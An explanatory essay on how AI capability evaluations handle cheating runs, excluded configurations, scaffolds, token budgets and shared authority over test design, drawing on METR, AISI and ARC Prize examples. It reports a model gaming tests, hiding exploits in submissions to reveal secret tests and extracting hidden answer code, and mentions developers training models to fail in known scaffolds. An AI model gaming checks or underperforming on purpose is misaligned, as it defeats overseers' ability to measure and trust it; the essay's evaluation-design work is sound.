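Excluding runs sometimes makes a result more accurate. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once successes that came from cheating no longer counted. The lower figure is more accurate because tricking the scoring software doesn't show that a model can do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tests models and decides their scores. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Software and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers check them before deciding the final scores. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code.

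Even with careful reviewers, the result can depend heavily on how the flagged runs are treated. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) published estimates for three ways of treating the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
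| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Its tasks can't give dependable measurements above 16 hours, and discarding the runs in which the model cheated left it with no data on several long tasks.

A model's score can depend on how the tester counts runs that involve cheating. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 are honest successes, 20 involve cheating and 40 are ordinary failures. The score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 40/80 = 50% if the tester discards the cheating runs. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly.

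METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as failure, a tester could therefore lower a score by choosing a prompt that encourages shortcuts, without leaving out any runs. The best response is usually to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the tester can publish several estimates, as METR did, so that readers can see how uncertain the result is.

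Cheating in a hacking test may itself be worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Testers shouldn't count these runs as solutions, but readers concerned about break-ins would want to know about them.

### Complete logs

Readers can't tell from the published scores alone whether a tester left out some configurations. They need some record of what the tester ran. A complete log would list every run with its configuration, date, token use, score and outcome, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped early. With such a log, readers could see whether the tester had run scaffold C and then dropped it.

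A tester could also leave runs out of the log. Someone with access to the computing records could check for this by comparing the total tokens used with the tokens logged. If each of the three scaffolds used its full limit of 100 million tokens on each of 100 tasks, the total would be 30 billion. Leaving out scaffold C would leave 10 billion tokens unexplained. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, are more likely to be able to make this comparison than outsiders who have the model for a few days.

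Publishing the full log could be dangerous, because the record of a successful run might contain a working attack. A developer could publish the configurations and scores and show the full records only to evaluators or regulators. Task-by-task results need not reveal how the model solved anything. Parupudi published whether each model answered each question correctly under each set-up, which lets anyone recalculate the paper's results in about ten seconds. If a developer published similar data for hacking tasks, with the tasks labelled by number, readers could leave out any scaffold and see how the results changed.

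Logs can't show the score of a configuration that nobody ran, so a developer that suspects scaffold C is dangerous can avoid an incriminating record by never trying it.

### Reasons and results for every exclusion

A log shows that a result is missing from the published grid, but readers also need to know why. Gringras gives a clear account of his exclusions. He removed 2,696 of 62,808 records:

- 2,000 because a different version of Gemini had answered the questions
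- 625 because the response was empty
- 66 because the saved prompt belonged to another question
- 5 because the AI judge couldn't score them

With this list, a reader can see that the largest exclusion was justified and also that it removed all of Gemini's results on flattery.

An outsider can confirm some reasons for excluding a result, such as an empty response or a crashed run, but it is much harder to confirm that a configuration was "unrealistic". A tester may also be more willing to call a configuration unrealistic after seeing it score high. Readers can check whether the tester applied the reason consistently. If the tester removed scaffold C because no small criminal group could build it, but kept a low-scoring scaffold that took just as long to build, the explanation is suspect.

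The tester should also report the result with and without the excluded data. Gringras did this for two models. With all models included, safety fell by 7.3 points with map-reduce. It fell by 5.6 points without Opus 4.6, which had helped build his testing software, and by 7.4 without GPT-5.2, whose settings he couldn't fully control. In its guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI similarly asks them to show which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

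For a ceiling claim, this requires only one more number. If S is the reported grid and X is everything the tester ran but excluded, then

highest score overall = the larger of max(S) and max(X).

If a tester left configurations out of a reported maximum, publishing the highest excluded score is therefore enough to correct it. If scaffold C had reached only 38%, excluding it wouldn't have changed whether the model crossed the danger line, and nobody would need to argue about whether the scaffold was realistic. At 52%, excluding it decides the outcome, so the reasons for doing so deserve close scrutiny. Correcting a median takes more work because readers need all the missing scores.

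This remedy probably offers the most benefit for the effort, since it takes almost no work and no new runs. It depends on the tester being honest about what X contains, so it works best alongside a log that someone else can check.

### Spot checks by outsiders

An outsider can test that honesty with spot checks, reading a random sample of runs to see whether the tester scored them correctly. If the tester had wrongly scored 10% of the runs, a sample of five, the minimum under the EU Code, would include at least one of the wrongly scored runs about 41% of the time, and a sample of thirty would include one about 96% of the time.

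Random checks are much less effective at finding a single dangerous configuration. If a developer left out 20 configurations and only one is dangerous, an outsider who tries five of them at random has a 25% chance of finding it. The odds improve if the outsider starts with the largest token limits, with scaffolds whose scores were still rising, and with the developer's own products. Checking one configuration on 100 tasks would cost about $1,000, based on the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid with a 50-million-token limit.

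Spot checks are also the only one of these remedies that can find a strong configuration the developer never tried. The outsider needs access to the model versions that the developer tested, including any with reduced refusals, and enough time to set up the scaffold. The possibility of a check may also discourage pruning if the developer can't predict which configurations the outsider will choose.

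The outsider must also be free to publish what it finds. OpenAI had to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

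## Fixing the set in advance, revising it, and dividing the authority over it

If a tester publishes the list of configurations before testing, anyone can compare the list with the results and see what is missing. But a fixed list prevents the tester from using what they learn during testing. Suppose a tester commits to three scaffolds and finds in the first week that the model loses track of long tasks, and that compaction fixes this. Under a strict rule, the tester must leave out the fix and publish a score they know is too low.

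An open list of configurations lets the evaluator add one that fixes a problem, but it also lets the evaluator decide when to stop. An evaluator who wants a low score can stop while the highest score is still below the danger threshold, and one who wants a high score can keep trying configurations until one exceeds it by chance.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by searching for configurations before they freeze the list, as METR does with its separate development and test sets. After the main runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. If a better method turns up later, the tester can finish running the original list, add the new configuration with a date, and report both results, for example 36% on the original list and 52% with the addition. Readers can then see the new result and still check the original list for gaps.

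### METR's revisions

METR uses its time-horizon tests to compare models, so it keeps to a small set of scaffolds. It still has to revise the tests as models improve. In January 2026, it released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

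METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the length of task that each model completes half the time.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
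| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold elicited slightly better performance from them. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 looks large but has wide margins of error. On the enlarged suite, o3's estimate was almost the same with both (116 and 119 minutes).

Most of the change in the published estimates came from changes to the tasks and from chance. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the shorter doubling time to updating its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. The revision improved the test but also made progress look faster. Readers could see this only because METR published the old and new estimates together.

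METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Re-estimating the 14 took roughly 14,000 runs, or around 1,000 per model. Anyone who plans to revise a set needs money for reruns and continued access to old model versions, which developers often retire.

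Mistakes in the analysis are easier to correct, because a tester can recalculate from completed runs. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. It published another revision in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation.

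### ARC-AGI-3's two scaffolds

The nonprofit ARC Prize responded to a dispute over its fixed scaffold by adding a second one. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. The benchmark tests reasoning and planning, not a dangerous capability, but the argument would also apply to a hacking test.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran its model through its own interface, with settings that kept the reasoning and compacted old text, and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder also reports that ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

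By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize was using both kinds of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two are used to answer different questions. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The "provider adapter" scaffold uses the memory features the developer designed for the model.

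| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 scores date from November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) links the 100% score to the provider adapter, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard scaffold. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The standard scaffold was therefore a poor guide to the most that even a user on a tight budget could get from the model.

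ARC Prize promised to report both results with clear labels, but labels can get lost when people repeat a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. Even ARC Prize's *Results* page lists only one score per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. Those scores match different scaffolds. They suggest a gain of 92 points between the two models, but the gain with the standard scaffold is 55 points.

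Testers also need to update a fixed set-up. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the standard prompt now includes an explicit invitation to carry notes forward. ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 per run in its testing policy, yet all twelve of the GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost more than $17,000. Enforcing the cap would have cut off the runs that showed what the model could do. A tester with such a rule should say in advance who may waive it, and should publish each waiver.

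### What carmakers did with a fixed test

Vehicle emissions tests have a much longer history of fixed public rules. For decades, the European Union tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds that lasted about 20 minutes. Carmakers knew every acceleration in advance, so they could tune engines and prepare test cars for the sequence.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions grew as they did so. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that new cars in 2001 emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that new cars in 2017 emitted 39% more. In 2014, it estimated that modern diesel cars on the road emitted about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had gone further and installed software that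 detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it.

From 2017, the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory cycle and added a test on public roads for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The road test has no fixed route, and any trip counts if it stays within set limits. These originally included a length of 90 to 120 minutes, roughly equal shares of town, country and motorway driving, and ranges for temperature and altitude. Regulators at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later tightened this. Carbon dioxide figures still come from the laboratory. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that carbon dioxide emissions on the road were still above the laboratory figures, by about 24% for petrol and 18% for diesel.

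A regulator of AI tests could use bounds in the same way. It could publish limits on the attacker's money, time, skills and access, then let an evaluator pick configurations within them without telling the developer which ones. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail in one known scaffold, but it would be much harder to do this for every scaffold a competent programmer might build.

The comparison is limited because an emissions test is meant to represent ordinary driving, while a dangerous-capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. Unannounced choices of configuration within the bounds guard against a developer preparing for the test, but the evaluator still has to search for the strongest configuration.

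### When to stop raising the budget

Token limits are the easiest part of a configuration to write a stopping rule for in advance. AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". It raises the budget and checks whether the hardest task the model can solve has stopped getting harder. With a budget below that point, a failure may only mean that the run ended too early.

To apply this, a tester must decide how large each increase should be and how many increases without a gain to allow before stopping. Suppose the two hardest tasks in a suite take people 12 and 20 hours, and a model needs 10 million tokens for the first and 30 million for the second. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 million adds nothing, so a tester who stops after one increase without a gain misses that the model can solve the 20-hour task. If the tester requires two such increases before stopping, the limit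 rises to 40 million and the model solves it.

Testers can also use AISI's data to estimate roughly how many tokens a suite needs. A task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that models need millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Testers can therefore know before starting that a limit of 50 million tokens is too low for an informative test of week-long tasks.

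The rule can also end testing too soon if it covers only the length of one run. On HealthBench, for example, repeated attempts raised scores sharply after longer runs had stopped helping. A tester should also check that reach has stopped growing with the number of attempts, at least where the attacker could recognise a success. If reach has stopped growing because the model has solved every task, the tester needs harder tasks.

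Sometimes the score does not level off during testing. OpenAI cites an AISI test on a simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the end. In such cases, the tester should publish the whole curve of score against budget, the gain from the last doubling and the reason for stopping. The reason matters because the result is a fair ceiling for the relevant attacker if the budget reached what that attacker could spend, but only a lower bound if the tester ran out of money or time.

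AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. Until those forecasts have a record of accuracy, testers should report them alongside the measured scores, not in place of them.

### What large grids cost

Large grids can cost much more than public leaderboards suggest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Those runs used about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 per run. AISI's limit of 50 million tokens is more than 400 times that average. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid, the same number of runs would cost about $217,000.

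Each added scaffold makes testing more expensive because it needs its own runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent, meaning one model in one scaffold, at about $800 for eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, so adding one scaffold for nine models would cost around $7,200. Setting up a single benchmark could also take someone a week before the leaderboard's team built shared software.

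Even this well-organised project has large gaps. Hardy and colleagues' counts for its nine benchmarks imply 438 possible model-scaffold pairings, but the leaderboard has results for only 287, about two-thirds.

For testers who only want to rank models, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, and that better planning could cut costs by up to 83%. Testers looking for the highest score have fewer ways to save. Trying every scaffold with a small token budget, then giving only the best one a large budget, risks choosing the wrong scaffold. In the invented grid from the previous section, scaffold C led scaffold B by 2 points at 1 million tokens and by 18 points at 100 million, a difference that a small trial would probably have missed.

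### Ways to divide the authority

Since no one party has the knowledge, independence and legal power to choose well alone, the obvious remedy is to share the decision. How they share it affects the result. Developers and evaluators could agree on every configuration together, much as OpenAI and its outside assessors agree on a scope at the start of each engagement. This sounds fair, but it gives each side a veto. Call the developer's list D and the evaluator's list E. If the tester runs only what appears on both lists, then

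highest score on both lists ≤ the smaller of max(D) and max(E).

Suppose the developer lists scaffolds A and B from the invented grid, and the evaluator lists B and C, all with 100 million tokens. They agree only on B, which scores 34%. If they ran every scaffold on either list, they would also test C, which scores 52% and crosses the danger line.

The parties could instead split the decision by dimension, so that each decides what it knows best. A regulator might describe the attacker, the developer might supply the scaffold, and the evaluator might set the budget. But the dimensions affect one another. Changing the reasoning setting moved GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 45 points with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, but by about 3 with the adapted one. A party that controls only one setting can't tell how much it matters, and a developer who supplies a weak scaffold can waste the evaluator's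 large budget.

How authority should be divided also depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the aim is to measure typical performance, Gundlach and colleagues suggest fixing the scaffold people will actually use. The developer is well placed to name that scaffold, but it has no similar standing to decide what an attacker would use.

### A floor that anyone can add to

For ceiling claims, a better division of authority has a public body publish a minimum set of configurations that every test must include, and an admissibility criterion based on a stated attacker. Developers and evaluators may each add any configuration that meets the criterion. Nobody may remove a configuration without publishing the reason and, if someone has already run it, its score.

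None of the organisations discussed so far has proposed this rule as a whole, but its parts already exist separately. OpenAI asks evaluators to treat Codex as a floor. The EU Code sets a general standard for elicitation but leaves the list to the company. ARC Prize promises to give a reason whenever it leaves out a reasoning setting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains that a customer-service scaffold was dropped, after the runs had been paid for, because leaked data had made the results invalid.

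The case for the rule follows from how a maximum behaves. If F is the floor, then

highest score overall = the largest of max(F), max(D) and max(E).

Adding a configuration can't lower this figure, so anyone who wants to understate a model's ability has to remove a configuration or avoid proposing one. The rule makes configurations easy to add and requires an explanation for removing them.

It also means that one competent and willing party is enough. Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of proposing the configuration that reveals a danger, the evaluator has a 50% chance, and the two are independent. There is then an 80% chance that at least one of them proposes it. If both had to propose it, as they would under a veto, the chance would be 30%. In practice both may use the same public scaffolds and miss the same things, which would make the advantage smaller.

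For example, a public body might require tests of at least the released model and a version that doesn't refuse, both in a public scaffold, with a budget that rises until doubling it twice doesn't raise the score. The developer adds its private scaffold, and the evaluator adds one that a single programmer could build. Everyone freezes this list before the main runs. In the second week, the evaluator finds a better way to manage memory, adds it to the list with the date, and runs it. The report gives the highest score from the frozen list and the highest score after the addition.

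The public body would need to revise the floor as models improve, perhaps every few months. It would also need a way to check compliance. In the EU, the Commission could use its power to run its own tests for this.

### Where the rule would fail

The most immediate problem is cost, because parties can propose configurations without paying to run them. If each configuration costs about $1,000 to run, an evaluator who proposed 200 would add $200,000 in costs and might delay a release by weeks. The public body could give each party a quota, or require proposers to pay for configurations above a certain number. A quota brings back some discretion, but each party can use it only to choose its own configurations, not to remove anyone else's.

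The larger the set, the more likely it is that some configuration scores high by luck. If 50 configurations each have a true score of 30%, the chance that at least one reaches 40% by luck is about 65%, compared with 22% for the twelve in the earlier example. Rerunning the highest-scoring configuration on new tasks solves this, but only if the evaluator has kept some unused. Good private tasks are expensive to write, and every use risks leaking them. Without the rerun, the rule would push developers to add safeguards or delay releases because of lucky scores, and they would have good reason to ignore it.

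Secrecy limits how fully a developer can explain in public why it removed a configuration, because a precise reason might show how to build a strong attack or reveal a trade secret. Gundlach and colleagues argue that companies may need to guard some scaffolds as carefully as the models themselves, and note that the scaffold behind Anthropic's Claude Code leaked by accident in March. In such cases, the developer could give the full reason to the public body and publish only its general type and the score. The public would then have to trust the public body, much as it now has to trust the developer.

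The parties will also disagree about additions. An evaluator may believe that a small criminal group could build a certain scaffold, while the developer thinks that only a specialist company could. The admissibility test narrows this disagreement but does not settle it. The developer gains from delay if the disputed configuration is excluded until someone decides, but including it lets the evaluator raise the score with an unrealistic attack. Wrongly including a configuration is easier to correct, because the tester can publish the highest score with and without it. A public body could then see whether its ruling would change anything before deciding which attackers could build the configuration.

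The rule that either side may freely add configurations suits only claims about a model's maximum score. When models are being compared, adding a configuration for just one of them makes the test unequal. Reporting results from both a standard and an adapted scaffold, each labelled, works better. The rule would also let either side shift a median score by adding configurations that score high or low.

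The hardest failure to prevent is a developer not proposing a strong private scaffold that it knows of. No one will ask for a reason, because nothing was removed from the set. The public body could require developers to include every scaffold they use in their products or their own research. That would catch a scaffold the company relies on every day, but not one it had chosen never to build.
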